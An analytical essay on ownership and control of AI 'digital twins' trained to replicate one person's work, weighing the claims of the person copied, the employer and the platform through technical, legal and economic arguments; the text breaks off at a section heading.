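# Who Should Own and Direct an AI Model Trained to Replicate One Person's Work

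## What a model of one person's work is made of, and what there is to own

A person-replicating model is an AI model or agent built to produce the work that one named individual would produce, such as the emails she would send or the judgements she would reach. Vendors usually sell it as a digital twin or an AI clone. The person copied is one of several parties with a claim to the model. Her employer paid for the work and usually keeps the records of it. The developer supplied the technology, but the term covers two often separate businesses. The base-model developer trains a general-purpose language model, and the platform builds and hosts the personal version on top of it. There is also a case for collective ownership, through unions or through trusts that manage data for many people.

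The idea is older than the products. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) defines a mimetic model as an algorithm trained on one individual's data in some domain and designed to simulate that individual in new situations. Its clearest example is chess, where researchers had already trained engines to play like particular players. It also cites early work on matching the diagnoses of particular doctors, and stresses that such a model is broader than any of its outputs. Employers generally own the memos their staff write, but ownership is less clear for a model that can keep writing memos in the same person's manner. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that such a model may capture someone's judgement and professional identity as well as their work product, and that the law on who owns it is unsettled.

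Much of the difficulty is that "it" is several things, which come into being at different stages and often sit with different companies.

### From work data to a working agent

Building a model of one person's work starts with work data, which are records of how that person does the job, such as messages, documents, calls and screen recordings. Twin1 AI (2026), a start-up that sells digital twins to law firms and banks, lists emails, meetings, documents and workplace systems as its sources. Other software infers what nobody wrote down. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, a 2025 paper, describes a system that looks at screenshots and writes plain statements about the user, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. One statement, scored at 0.8, is that the user is currently writing a particular section of the paper itself.

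The simplest way to use the data is retrieval. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) uses a typical set-up. Software cuts the person's history into chunks of 256 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the five chunks whose numbers are closest, and pastes them in front of the question. The base model, the general-purpose model underneath, then answers with those passages included in its input. The builder adds a memory store but doesn't change the base model. The store may hold raw chunks, inferred statements or more organized notes. For instance, the assistant made by the start-up Town builds what Platformer describes as a wiki, with pages on the user's communication style and work patterns.

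Retrieval supplies facts but little of how the person works, so many builders add a persona prompt, a written description of the person's manner that the software gives the base model with each request. A language model can write this description. *CounterPersona* (2026), a paper on defences against unauthorised copying, prints instructions for this, under which the model reads a whole dialogue and records the target's wording, questioning habits, reasoning habits and decision tendencies. It must keep contradictions, preserve differences between earlier and later behaviour, and invent no biography. The result is a single file of behavioural instructions that an agent can install. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (2026) describes a system for copying a colleague from documents and review comments. The system splits the result into a work file and a persona file, which the user can correct, share or roll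 back to an earlier version.

*When Agents Learn to Be You* (2026) defines a distillation function D that takes a person's traces T and returns a skill, s = D(T). An agent equipped with s then answers any task x in a way shaped by s, without using the original traces. This matters for ownership because s is an ordinary text file, and someone who has copied it can attach it to a different agent without ever seeing the emails it came from.

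Training an adapter goes further and changes the model's behaviour through its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each weight matrix W of the base model frozen and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here A and B are two thin matrices, the rank r sets how thin they are, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W is a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, it holds 16 million numbers, while at rank 8 A and B together hold 64,000. Training adjusts only A and B, so the adapter is a small separate file. The research system in *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) saves one adapter for each user and loads it by user ID when it is needed. But BA is a correction to one particular W, so anyone who takes an adapter elsewhere also needs that W to use it.

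Chakravorty (2026), in *Small Is Enough*, trained such adapters for a single author of scientific papers. About 36 papers yielded 487 usable paragraphs. Three small language models paraphrased each paragraph into machine-sounding prose, and Chakravorty then trained the adapter to turn the paraphrase back into the original, counting errors only on the author's own words. The author's documents never left the author's machine, so the technique itself does not require a platform. But the rewrites recovered little of the author's personal style. Deng found that adapters captured a writer's manner better than retrieval did on one base model, but this advantage nearly disappeared on another. Retrieval was far better at recognising when the history held no answer.

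Even the adapter trained on one person's files, which seems the most personal part of the assembly, has much in common with other people's adapters. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) compared adapters trained separately for different users. Thirty-two directions of change, learned from one group of users, accounted for between 54% and 68% of the changes (measured by their energy, roughly their squared size) in the adapters of people outside the group. Random directions accounted for under 1%. The paper also tested a system that keeps a shared bank of corrections, selects from it according to each user's history, and trains only eight numbers for each new person, compared with 4.19 million for a private adapter. The shared system did better than the private adapter on all twelve measures.

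Those measures came from a standard set of personalisation tasks, such as predicting how a user would rate a product. It's an open question whether professional judgement compresses so well. If it does, a right to "your adapter" could be a right to eight numbers that are meaningless without the platform's shared bank. The bank comes from other users' histories, so no one person being copied has an obvious claim to it.

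The last step connects the model to the tools of the job. The platform receives access keys, the credentials that let software read a mailbox or post in a chat channel. Read access keeps the memory store up to date, while write access lets the model act as an agent, for example by sending an email it has drafted. Other software may also connect to the model. Twin1 runs a server using the Model Context Protocol, an interface that gives AI agents access to outside data and tools, so that a firm's other agents can use the information a twin holds.

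### Seven parts and their holders

The finished product consists of the work data, the base model, the adapter (where there is one), the memory store with its persona prompt, the person's name and voice, the outputs, and the access keys. Each part can have a different holder, as is visible on small platforms. The *Privacy* page (2026) of twise, a service for making and talking to twins, lists one outside company for logins, another for the database, a third that passes requests to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a fourth for cloned voices. Twise also keeps the voice recording a user uploads, so that it can clone the voice again or answer a challenge.

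The holders of these parts have unequal power. Someone with only the work data can build another copy, given time and a base model, but an adapter can't be used without the base model it was trained on. Whoever can revoke the access keys can immediately stop the agent from acting, though the drafts it has already written stay where they are and the memory store remains until someone deletes it.

### Holding, directing and being paid

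"Who owns the model?" combines three questions: who holds the asset, who gives it instructions, and who receives the income. Finance routinely assigns these roles to different parties. A custodian bank holds a pension fund's shares, an investment manager votes them, and the pensioners receive the income, so deciding who holds the shares doesn't decide who should vote them.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues made part of the same separation, distinguishing the target whose behaviour the model simulates, the creator who builds it, the operator who uses it, and the interactor who deals with it. The creator roughly corresponds to whoever holds the model and the operator to whoever directs it, although a creator can hand the model over and keep nothing. None of the four roles is defined by who gets paid. They raise payment in an example of an online course that builds a model of each human teaching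 assistant and lets students pick the one whose style they prefer. The course then earns something from the assistants' work while the assistants are elsewhere, and they ask what consent and compensation the assistants are due.

Almost anyone can direct a model of one person's work. Max Hancock, in an essay for The Drift, describes Delve, a start-up that sells managers profiles of their own staff, including a chatbot version of an employee that a manager can question after the employee has gone home. The employee gives the chatbot no instructions. The essay also describes how the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman trained a twin on his own books, articles and media appearances and had it give a conference keynote. Hoffman is both the person copied and the operator, so there is hardly any conflict over instructions. Most employees will fall between these two cases, with some say over the model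 but less than their employer.

### Two systems in use

Millennium Management, a hedge fund with $97 billion in assets, is offering each of its more than 7,000 employees a personal AI assistant, which it calls a digital twin. About 1,600 were already in use, according to Hedgeweek's *Millennium rolls out personal AI 'twins' to more than 7,000 employees*, which relayed reporting by Business Insider on 30 September 2026. Employees email their twin and choose which applications it can access. It does research, prepares for meetings and sorts the inbox. Millennium's AI product manager has hers read AI news overnight and pick out relevant internal updates before she starts work.

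Each of these assistants has its own identity, email address, permissions and audit trail, and none can make decisions on an employee's behalf. Despite their name, they do not imitate anyone. Each learns how its user likes to work, which is much less than learning to do the work as she would. Still, it accumulates a record of her preferences. If she leaves after three years, a successor or the fund might find that record useful, so the question of who holds it arises even without imitation.

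Twin1's product does imitate its user. The company launched publicly in August 2026 with $20 million in seed funding, and it names the law firms Linklaters, Orrick and Dechert among its customers. It describes each twin as a continuously evolving model of a person's knowledge, context and judgement that can answer questions and act for her autonomously. Artificial Lawyer's *Ex-Eigen Team Raises $20m Seed For Twin1* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the twin drafts replies in the user's own style, adjusts the style to the recipient, and lets her review, edit or reject a message before it goes out. The company also calls the twin "an AI version of you to the extent you decide". It says customers report that the system automates 30% to 50% of their professionals' communications work.

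Some researchers think such a system should do less than that. In *From Role to Person*, Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) use the term "twin agent" for software that represents a particular colleague in her absence, and say it should never impersonate her or commit to actions on her behalf. Millennium's assistants stay well within those limits. Twin1's can exceed them, depending on the settings, so it matters who controls the settings.

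Several parties control the twin. The user chooses which sources it reads and which colleagues may query it, as SiliconANGLE's *Twin1 AI raises $20M to put an AI twin behind every knowledge worker* (2026) explains, but company policy and permissions inherited from the firm's other systems also apply. In its launch announcement, Twin1 promises individuals control over their twins and enterprises control over their data, proprietary knowledge and governance policies. Both promises can hold while an employee works at the firm, but they conflict when she resigns. In Artificial Lawyer's *Interview with Twin1 CEO Lewis Liu* (2026), Liu says the product helps firms preserve the knowledge of their lawyers, including partners close to retirement, and this benefit is worth most to the firm after the partner has left.

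Liu also says that Twin1 can swap one base model for another, and that the company thinks its lasting value is in the layer of institutional knowledge, permissions and interaction history above the model. Customer data does not train Twin1's models or anyone else's. If that is right, each lawyer's likeness is presumably in the memory store and the instructions around it, not in a personal adapter, and a dispute over a Twin1 twin would mostly be about that store.

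### The analyst at the bank

We can test the competing claims on an invented case. An analyst has spent six years at a bank writing credit memos, which recommend for or against a loan. With her agreement, the bank hires a platform to build a model that drafts memos as she would and answers colleagues' questions about her past ones. The platform runs it on a base model licensed from an AI laboratory. Real firms already combine similar parts. Anthropic and the fund Millennium are building a digital risk analyst that combines the fund's proprietary data with Anthropic's model, Claude. That system fills a role, though, and isn't presented as a copy of any one employee.

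| Part | In the analyst's case | Who holds it at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Work data | Six years of memos, emails, call notes and spreadsheets | The bank |
| Base model | A general-purpose language model | The laboratory, which licenses the platform to run it and train adapters on it |
| Adapter | Weights trained on her memos | The platform, on its own servers, for the bank's account |
| Memory store | Searchable chunks of her files, and the persona prompt | The platform, for the bank's account |
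| Name and voice | Her name on its messages, and a cloned voice for internal calls | The analyst, who has let the bank use them; the platform keeps the recording |
| Outputs | Draft memos and answers to colleagues | The bank |
| Access keys | Credentials for email, the document system and the loan database | The bank issues and can revoke them; the platform stores them |

The bank decides what the model may do and who may query it, the analyst assigns it tasks and corrects its drafts, and the terms of the platform and the laboratory prohibit certain uses. The bank keeps whatever the model earns or saves, while the analyst's salary stays the same. The bank pays the platform a subscription, from which the platform pays the laboratory for use of the base model.

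Gowling WLG advises employers to settle ownership, permitted use and rights after employment in the employment agreement. The bank and the analyst signed her contract before anyone thought of training a model to copy her work. It gives the bank her work product but has no clause about a model that can produce more of it.

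## The case for the person who is copied

The bank could move the analyst's model to another platform, or replace the base model, and still have much the same thing. If it removed everything that came from her, it would have a general-purpose language model that writes generic credit memos. To claim the model, she needs to argue that contributing what makes it distinctive gives her ownership of it.

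### Identity and personal data

Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument of this kind in *Who Owns My AI Twin?*, a legal paper first circulated in 2024. They call such models "AI twins" and hold that the person copied is the "moral and legal" owner. They argue from both identity and data, and the two arguments support different rights.

The argument from identity is that a twin extends a person into the digital world, much as an arm or a face presents her in the physical one. This argument gets stronger as the twin does more. Jurcys and colleagues describe a range from imitating someone's voice or style, to simulating her reasoning, to acting on her behalf, to a full replica that might outlast her. The analyst's model simulates her reasoning when it drafts a memo for her to check. Once the bank lets it answer colleagues in her name, they may treat its answers as her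 word, and she has more reason to demand a say. *A Private Law Framework for Personal AI Replicas* (Jurcys, Kozuka and Fenwick, 2026) adds that such replicas involve dignity, autonomy and moral agency as well as money. But people don't own their faces the way they own their cars, and they can't sell their faces, so the argument from identity supports a right to control the model better than a right to trade it.

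Jurcys and colleagues argue that whoever owns a person's data has the claim to that person's twin, because only the data makes it a twin of that person. The software and servers change over time, and another provider can supply them. Jurcys and colleagues call the data the ghost and the software and servers the shell, after the Japanese anime *Ghost in the Shell*.

This requires that people can own data, which most American and European legal scholars have denied, partly because nobody had defined "data" clearly enough to say what the owner would own. Jurcys and colleagues reply with three tests that they trace to Roman property law: the asset must have clear boundaries, be under the owner's exclusive control, and have value to the owner. Suppose someone downloads her records from Google, her fitness tracker and her doctor, and puts them in a private store that only she can open. The store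 marks the boundary, and her password gives her exclusive control. As evidence that the data has value to her, Jurcys and colleagues cite research on what people think their data is worth and the widespread worry about leaks.

The analyst has no such store. The bank holds her memos and emails, controls who can open them and plainly values them, so by these tests it has a better claim to them than she does. Jurcys and colleagues do limit the tests to data in a person's own store, which leaves out most of what goes into a model of someone's work.

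Fenwick and Jurcys (2025), in *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, go further. If a corporation creates an AI replica of you, they write, you own it and keep the ultimate rights over its "use, transfer, or deletion". The three tests no longer help at this point, so the argument from identity has to do the work. (Jurcys also co-founded Prifina, a personal-data company, which would presumably benefit if people started keeping their own data.)

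Owning data is also different from owning what someone else builds from it. The subject of a biography supplies nearly everything that makes the book distinctive, but the biographer still owns the copyright. The analyst can answer that a biography doesn't do its subject's job or reply to her colleagues. That's a good answer, but it's based on what the model does and would hold even if she had never owned any data.

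Jurcys and colleagues are more persuasive on what ownership would have to include. A twin runs only while a platform hosts it, unlike a mechanical watch, which keeps working whatever its buyer's relationship with the maker. They say the person's ownership is illusory if the platform can cut her off whenever it likes. They want her to have a guarantee against this and to be able to move the twin elsewhere.

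### Renting out the model

Richard Skellett, chief analyst at the technology consultancy Bloor Research, built a commercial version of the same idea. According to Mortgage Professional America's *Digital twins are coming. Is HR ready?*, he spent three years feeding his meetings, research, presentations and ways of reasoning into a text-based model called Digital Richard. His firm now offers every new employee a "Digital Me". One analyst's model covered a maternity leave, and another used one to manage a phased retirement.

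Skellett thinks an employer only ever rents a worker. The worker always keeps the model, and the employer pays for access to it. If the worker leaves, the employer can go on renting the model, and her next employer can hire both. Bloor pays its staff for outcomes rather than hours, so a model that produces more should earn its owner more. The analyst is on a fixed salary and would have to negotiate a separate fee.

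Skellett's colleague Cheney Hamilton gives the reasoning in *‘Digital Me’ is turning human capability into corporate assets*. Hamilton argues that businesses have always paid for capability, meaning how someone solves problems and makes decisions, and counted hours because hours were easy to count. A model breaks the link between hours and capability because it can keep producing work after the person has left. Hamilton calls this "extraction" if the person then has no control, recognition or share of the value. This is a decent argument for tying the person's pay to the use of the model, but that doesn't require owning the model, because a contract could provide the payments and leave ownership with the bank.

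Nobody seems to have tested the rental model yet in the hard cases, where someone takes a model to a competitor or rents it back to a former employer. In the examples from Bloor, the person was on leave or gradually retiring. Bloor is also promoting the idea, and slides from Bloor Research (2026) describe Digital Me as "a digital asset everyone can own" and as job protection for those most at risk.

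The employer's secrets become a problem when an employee moves to a competitor. The analyst's model holds borrowers' unpublished accounts, the bank's limits for different kinds of loan, and colleagues' frank opinions about clients. If she takes the model to another lender, she takes all of this too, and much of it is confidential to protect the borrowers as well as the bank.

*Who are you?* (2026) describes a similar problem outside work. Its lead author built an imitator from a personal message archive, which was full of other people's private information. The researchers removed those people's names, which they note can limit the system's ability to recall useful information. Removing names wouldn't be enough for credit memos, because a memo about the only shipyard in a small town identifies the borrower without naming it. Someone can delete such a passage from the memory store, but if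 the platform has also trained an adapter on it, the safe course is to train a new adapter on cleaned memos. The new model would have less information to draw on, and it's hard to predict how much of the analyst's judgement would survive.

I think the objection defeats any right to take the whole model with her when she leaves. It is a much weaker objection to renting the model back to the same bank, since no files have to leave the bank. It also doesn't count against a right to make the bank stop using the model after she has gone.

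Kaelyn Lowmaster, who researches the future of work at the advisory firm Gartner, told Mortgage Professional America that employers might pay royalties for using someone's name, image and "thought work", similar to the deals that let US college athletes earn money from their names, images and likenesses. She presents this as a chance to pay people more fairly, and warns against using the models to get more productivity for less pay.

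The analyst's case differs from the athletes' because her model does the work itself, whereas a company that licenses a quarterback's face for an advert still needs the quarterback to play. If the bank owed her royalties only for her name and likeness, it could rename the model "Credit Assistant" and stop paying, while the model went on assessing loans as she would. The royalties therefore have to cover the thought work, which athletes' deals don't cover. That is also the hardest part to measure, especially if the bank blends her model with those of ten other analysts.

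### Staying needed

Rent and royalties both assume that the employer still wants something only this worker can supply. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI and political power, are concerned with what happens when it doesn't. They make a much larger argument about the whole economy, but part of it supports the analyst's claim:

1. Powerful institutions invest in people mostly because they need them.
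2. AI that replaces people's labour removes the need.
3. Models that carry a person's judgement and tacit knowledge (what she knows from experience but has never written down), and that stay under her control, preserve it.

To support the claim about institutions, Drago and Laine argue that states build schools because educated people pay more tax, and that technology companies do their engineers' laundry because engineers can leave. Their main evidence is the resource curse, the tendency of states that depend on oil or mineral income to neglect their citizens. They quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per head, a little over $8,000 a year. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut child mortality from 159 to 9 deaths per thousand births, while Equatorial Guinea reduced it only from 263 to 109.

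But the comparison also shows that a government can have the bad incentive and still look after people. Drago and Laine accept this, and attribute Oman's generosity to its rulers' fear of revolt and Norway's success with its oil to institutions that were already strong. So the premise describes a strong tendency that laws and organised workers can push against.

Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring juniors first, then lay off the layers above them as AI improves, reaching the executives last. A person-replicating model could disturb this order. The analyst is safer than a new graduate because she has six years of experience that a general model lacks. If the bank holds a good copy of her, it has much of that experience without her, and she could become dispensable before general AI can replace analysts as a class.

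The same file therefore gives the analyst bargaining power if she controls it and takes that power away if the bank does. Drago and Laine want it to be easy for individuals to fine-tune models on their own knowledge and taste. They imagine an economy of agents, each tied to one person and earning that person an income. They reason that once AI can process anything cheaply, inputs will be the scarce resource, including people's local knowledge. The pair have since founded Workshop Labs, which builds personal models.

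It is uncertain how much of that knowledge a model captures. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which builds models of individuals from survey data, calls every digital twin "by design a lossy representation". Whatever the model misses is a reason to keep employing the analyst, but it also lowers the rent anyone would pay for the model.

### How long the argument lasts

The claim that institutions invest in the people they need doesn't depend on further progress in AI. The claim about replacement depends on AI becoming good and cheap enough, and on whether people have time to retrain or pass laws first. The remedy depends most on how fast AI improves, because it works only while a general model can't match the analyst without learning from her. Drago and Laine acknowledge that the remedy is temporary. They want to extend the period in which people still matter economically, so that more of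 them can acquire a stake in the AI economy before that period ends. In April 2025, they expected to have at least a few years.

The evaluator METR had found that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. If that trend continued, according to The Intelligence Curse, it would be almost seven years before AI could complete tasks that take a person a month with 80% accuracy, and almost nine years before it could do the same for tasks that take a year.

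By the forecast, as of December 2026, twenty months on, a little over five years should remain before AI can do month-long tasks. That is about nine doublings, or a factor of 512. Even if a month means all 720 hours, the forecast implies that today's AI can do tasks of about 1.4 hours. In fact, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The comparison is rough because "often" is looser than 80%. Taken at face value, an eight-hour task is two and a half doublings ahead of the forecast, or about a year and a half early.

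Some of the essay's qualitative judgements have held up less well. It said that acting over long periods was one of the things AI did worst, and it cited the popularity of Cursor, a coding tool that kept the programmer in charge, as a reassuring sign. Models now work as agents, alone or in large teams, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

The forecast about junior staff looks better supported. *Human by Design* (2026), a report from the British standards body BSI, finds that businesses appear to be using AI to make cuts or freeze recruitment. This fits the first stage of the process Drago and Laine describe, though it isn't evidence that the cuts will reach the most senior staff. BSI also points out that firms will still need people with judgement, and that people develop judgement by doing the work. A bank that has stopped training juniors would therefore have an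 obvious reason to copy its remaining senior staff.

Drago and Laine expected vague tasks that depend on a lot of context to take longer to automate than software work, and a credit decision can be such a task. The analyst may know that one finance director's forecasts are always a fifth too high, which no general model can learn from the public internet. So her knowledge may keep its value for longer than a programmer's. But AI has moved faster than the essay assumed, so I'd shorten the estimate of how long the remedy can work. This also makes it tempting for her to take a lump sum now.

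### Selling the model or licensing it

Drago and Laine support markets where people profit from their data, provided that those people don't give up their advantage "irreversibly and unfairly cheaply". An ordinary employment contract could make the analyst do this. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Once It Has Been Trained, Who Will Own My Digital Twin?* (2024) cites the University of Illinois, which owns the intellectual property that its employees develop in their work, apart from traditional academic works such as course notes and scholarly publications. The article asks whether anyone would turn down a job there over this policy. If the law made the analyst the owner of her model and let her sell it, the bank could add a sentence to its standard contract that transfers ownership to the bank when she signs.

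The economics that Jurcys and colleagues cite doesn't protect her from this. They draw on the idea that a resource does best with a single owner, and on the Coase theorem, which holds that when rights are clear and bargaining is easy, resources go to whoever values them most, regardless of who owned them first. If the model is worth more to the bank than to the analyst, the theorem predicts that the bank will buy it. Her initial ownership then affects only the price, and a person who needs the job would struggle to hold out for a good one.

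Her consent to the copying raises the same difficulty. For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people for about an hour each about companies training AI on their work. Seven were artists or designers, six were writers and seven were programmers. Twelve had an employer and the rest freelanced. The researchers recruited them through acquaintances and the freelancing site Fiverr, and two of the researchers analysed every interview together.

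Almost all the participants wanted companies to ask first. The exceptions were employees who thought the company already owned what they made. Everyone wanted payment, but many employees considered their salary enough while they stayed and wanted more if the company kept using their work after they left. This is close to Skellett's position, though the participants had no model to sell.

Employees also doubted that they could refuse. One software engineer said that staff can't really tell the company not to train on their code. Kyi and colleagues conclude that when work is hard to find, the freedom to say no "may exist only in theory". Another engineer was fairly relaxed about sharing code because the tools were still weak, but would be much more reluctant if the tools could learn enough from it to threaten future jobs. Almost all the participants thought AI wasn't yet good enough to replace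 them. Anyone who gave permission for that reason agreed to something milder than the same permission allows now.

We can't infer how common these views are from interviews with twenty people whose average age was under 29. The interviews were also about generative models in general, and none of the participants faced a copy of themselves, which might well alarm them more. But they were less concerned about work they did for an employer than about personal projects, so we shouldn't assume that the analyst would object to a model of her credit memos.

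One response to both kinds of pressure is to give her a right that she can license but never sell. *A vision for global privacy bridges* (2020) proposes international data markets in which people permanently keep their ownership claim to their personal information and can trade only rights to use it. Most of the experts interviewed for the proposal wanted to keep this kind of ownership separate from private property.

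If the analyst had sold the model, the bank would keep it after she resigned, whereas if she had licensed it for the length of her employment, the bank would have to ask her again. By then she would no longer need its salary and would know what the model could do. A licence wouldn't make her first agreement any freer, because the bank could demand one as a condition of the job just as easily as a sale, but it would stop an agreement made under pressure from lasting for ever. The law would also have to limit the licence's terms, since an exclusive, permanent and irrevocable licence is effectively a sale.

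Outright sale has some advantages. If she sells the model to the bank, the bank's secrets stay there. She also gets her money early, which matters if general models may soon make hers worthless. A licence renewable every two years is worth little if nobody wants it the second time. Under a licence-only right, she would still need the bank's permission, or a version of the model with the secrets removed, before she could license it to anyone else.

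When the licence expires, the bank can delete the model and build another from her memos. So a right over one adapter or memory store would give the analyst very little. She would need a right over the act of copying how she works, whichever files the bank uses to do it. The closest existing right is the right of publicity, which covers commercial uses of a person's name, likeness or voice. It would have to be much broader to cover how she works.

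## The case for the employer

The bank can base its claim on ordinary rights, without needing a new one. It paid for the memos and owns the copyright in them, the loan files hold its secrets, it paid for the model, and it will have to answer to a borrower if the model makes a bad mistake. But most of these arguments support a claim to something less than the model itself.

### Copyright in the work

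In the United States, the analyst's credit memos are works made for hire. Under the Copyright Act of 1976, the employer counts as the author of anything an employee prepares within the scope of her employment, and owns the copyright unless the two have agreed otherwise in a signed document. The memos easily meet the criteria courts use to decide what falls within that scope: they are the kind of work the employer hired her to do, she wrote them mostly in working hours and at the workplace, and she wrote them at least partly to serve the employer.

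A company does not automatically own the copyright in a freelancer's work. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a charity had commissioned a sculpture of a homeless family, and the Supreme Court held that the sculptor was not its employee. He worked in his own studio with his own tools and received no benefits. A commissioned piece can still be a work made for hire, but only if it fits one of nine categories in the Copyright Act and both sides sign a document saying it is one. A bank that hires its analysts as contractors therefore needs them to assign their copyright in writing if it wants to own their work.

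British law reaches nearly the same result. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the employee remains the author, but the employer is the first owner of the copyright in what she writes in the course of her employment, unless they agree otherwise.

In much of continental Europe, copyright law favours the employee by default. In Germany, only a human can be an author, and she can't transfer her copyright while she is alive. She can grant rights to use the work, and if her contract is vague, courts look to its purpose to decide which uses she allowed. French law also leaves the copyright with the employee, and voids a blanket assignment of all her future works. Both countries make an exception for computer programs, which the employer may exploit. So an analyst in Frankfurt, unlike her colleague in New York, could argue that the bank needed her memos to decide on loans, and that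 training a model to replace her is a different purpose.

But even in New York, the bank owns only the texts of her memos. American copyright excludes ideas, methods and systems, so the bank's copyright doesn't cover how she assesses a loan, such as how she weighs a weak balance sheet against good management. As the owner of the memos, the bank can copy them into a training set without a copyright licence from her.

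The bank may not have copyright in what the model writes. American courts and the Copyright Office require a human author, so no one holds copyright in a memo that the model drafts alone. Most drafts will combine human and model writing, because a colleague edits them. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, argue that it is often impossible to tell which parts of such work came from the human, and that the law may have to treat both contributions as equivalent. Until the law does so, secrecy protects the bank's drafts better than copyright.

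### From the records to the model

Josh Bersin, who runs a human-resources advisory firm, suggests in *Arriving Now….. The Digital Twin* (2025) that when a senior person leaves, the inventions, work and intellectual property they created at work belong to the company. He moves quickly from owning the work to keeping the model, suggesting that one big use of a digital twin is to retain what leavers knew. He adds that he is "certainly not an IP lawyer". Bersin also describes six months of testing twins from the start-up Viven for everyone in a firm of more than 45 people. The software takes in their emails, meetings, messages and documents, and Bersin's own twin can draw on 15 years of email. Colleagues ask a twin questions, and the person it is modelled on can see who asked what.

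Bersin's argument is strong where it concerns information. A company that owns its correspondence with a client can let staff search it after the account manager has left, and much of what his firm's twins do is search. But he also writes that each twin "behaves like that person", and owning the correspondence doesn't settle who owns that behavior. Supplying the material doesn't make the bank the owner of what someone builds from it, just as it doesn't make the analyst the owner.

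The bank has a better answer than she had, because it also paid to build the model. It pays for the platform subscription and the staff who test the drafts, and it loses that money if the model is useless. It also has a good reason to want the model to work. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) cites the rollout of an assistant to more than 5,000 customer-support workers. The assistant was trained on the conversations of the most successful workers, and productivity rose by 15% on average, with the largest gains among novices and less skilled workers. A firm that had to switch off such a system whenever a good worker resigned would be reluctant to pay for another.

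But the arguments from funding and from data can support different owners. In The Scholarly Kitchen, Todd Carpenter, who directs the standards organisation NISO, considers training an agent on the million words he has written, using his own computer and subscription. He thinks NISO could still claim the agent because it owns most of the writing. The agent would be his under the argument from funding.

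Employers usually try to close such gaps with an invention assignment clause, in which the employee transfers inventions and other intellectual property to the firm. They need one because in American patent law an invention belongs first to the person who made it. The clause's wording can determine who owns an invention. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), a Stanford researcher had agreed to assign his inventions to the university later, then signed a company's visitor form that assigned them to the company immediately. The company's form prevailed, and the Supreme Court held that federal funding had not automatically given Stanford ownership.

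However good the wording, these clauses cover things the employee made, but the platform made the adapter. The analyst contributed six years of judgement, which isn't an invention. If the clause also lists "know-how", the bank has a better argument, but then it is claiming something she needs in order to work anywhere else.

Patent law also has intermediate solutions. If an employee made an invention with the employer's time and materials but hasn't assigned the patent, American courts may give the employer a "shop right" to keep using the invention free of charge, without owning the patent. This is only an analogy for a model of someone's judgement, but it fits the bank's investment rather well. The bank could keep using the model but couldn't license it to other lenders.

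Britain lets the employer own the patent on an employee's invention but gives the employee a fair share if the patent brings the firm an outstanding benefit. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court awarded Ian Shanks £2 million for a glucose-testing invention that had earned Unilever about £24 million. Under a similar rule, the bank could own the model and still owe the analyst money for it.

### Trade secrets and general skill

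A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The bank's lending limits qualify, and the borrowers' unpublished accounts may too. The model as a whole may also qualify, since the bank guards it and other lenders would pay for it.

This argument conflicts with an old rule that employees take their general skill and knowledge with them when they leave. In *Herbert Morris v Saxelby* (1916), Lord Shaw said that objective knowledge, such as customers' names, belongs to the employer, but that a worker's aptitudes and skill "are his own property; they are himself". The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 likewise gives employers no ground for restricting employees' use of the experience and skills they honestly acquired in the normal course of their work. In *Wexler v. Greenberg* (1960), the Pennsylvania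 Supreme Court let a chemist who had joined a competitor use formulas he had worked out for his old employer. It did so largely because the formulas came from his own skill and the employer had never confided them to him.

Lord Shaw's distinction worked because skill couldn't be an object. A model trained to replicate a person's work turns their skill into an object that the bank can store, copy and switch on, which raises the question of whether the skill then belongs to the bank.

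The Ohio Supreme Court considered the reverse situation in *Al Minor & Associates v. Martin* (2008), where a pension analyst left his firm and approached its clients from memory, without taking a list. The court held that he had still misused a trade secret, because it makes no difference whether information is on paper or in someone's head. By the same reasoning, the bank analyst's skill doesn't become the bank's secret just because a platform has put it in a file. The bank should lose if it trains a model on her judgement and then sues her for using that judgement at another lender.

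The general-skill rule protects workers whose former employers try to restrict them. It has never obliged an employer to discard knowledge, so it doesn't require the bank to give up its copy. If the analyst had written a manual on lending to shipyards, the bank would have kept it, even though she kept the ability it described. Most skill left with the worker only because firms had no way to keep it. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that workers once took their methods with them in their memories and personal notes, but that methods held in an assistant the employer controls no longer leave by default. Yang Chen (2026), in *The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning*, counts the general-skill rule among several protections that "largely dissolve upon closer inspection", and calls the result a "rights mirage".

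So the bank can keep a model that captures the analyst's skill, and she can keep using that skill herself. This favors the bank more than it may seem to, because only the model can write fifty memos overnight. Courts developed the rule so that people could change jobs and earn a living, and a model used inside the bank interferes with this less than one the bank rents to every lender that might have hired her. If judges extend the rule to models at all, they would more naturally start with commercial licensing than with internal use.

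How the bank built the model may matter more than any of this. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler*, a 1980s English case about a sales manager who left to sell chickens in competition with his employer, one factor was whether the confidential information could easily be isolated from what he was free to use. For a model that replicates a person, that depends on the technical design. Ekelhart and colleagues find that the client's details can often be redacted from prompts and templates while keeping the craft. In an adapter, nobody can separate the two. A bank that thoroughly mixes her judgement with its borrowers' data therefore has a stronger reason to refuse to release any of it, even though the bank and the platform chose the design.

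### Answering for the model

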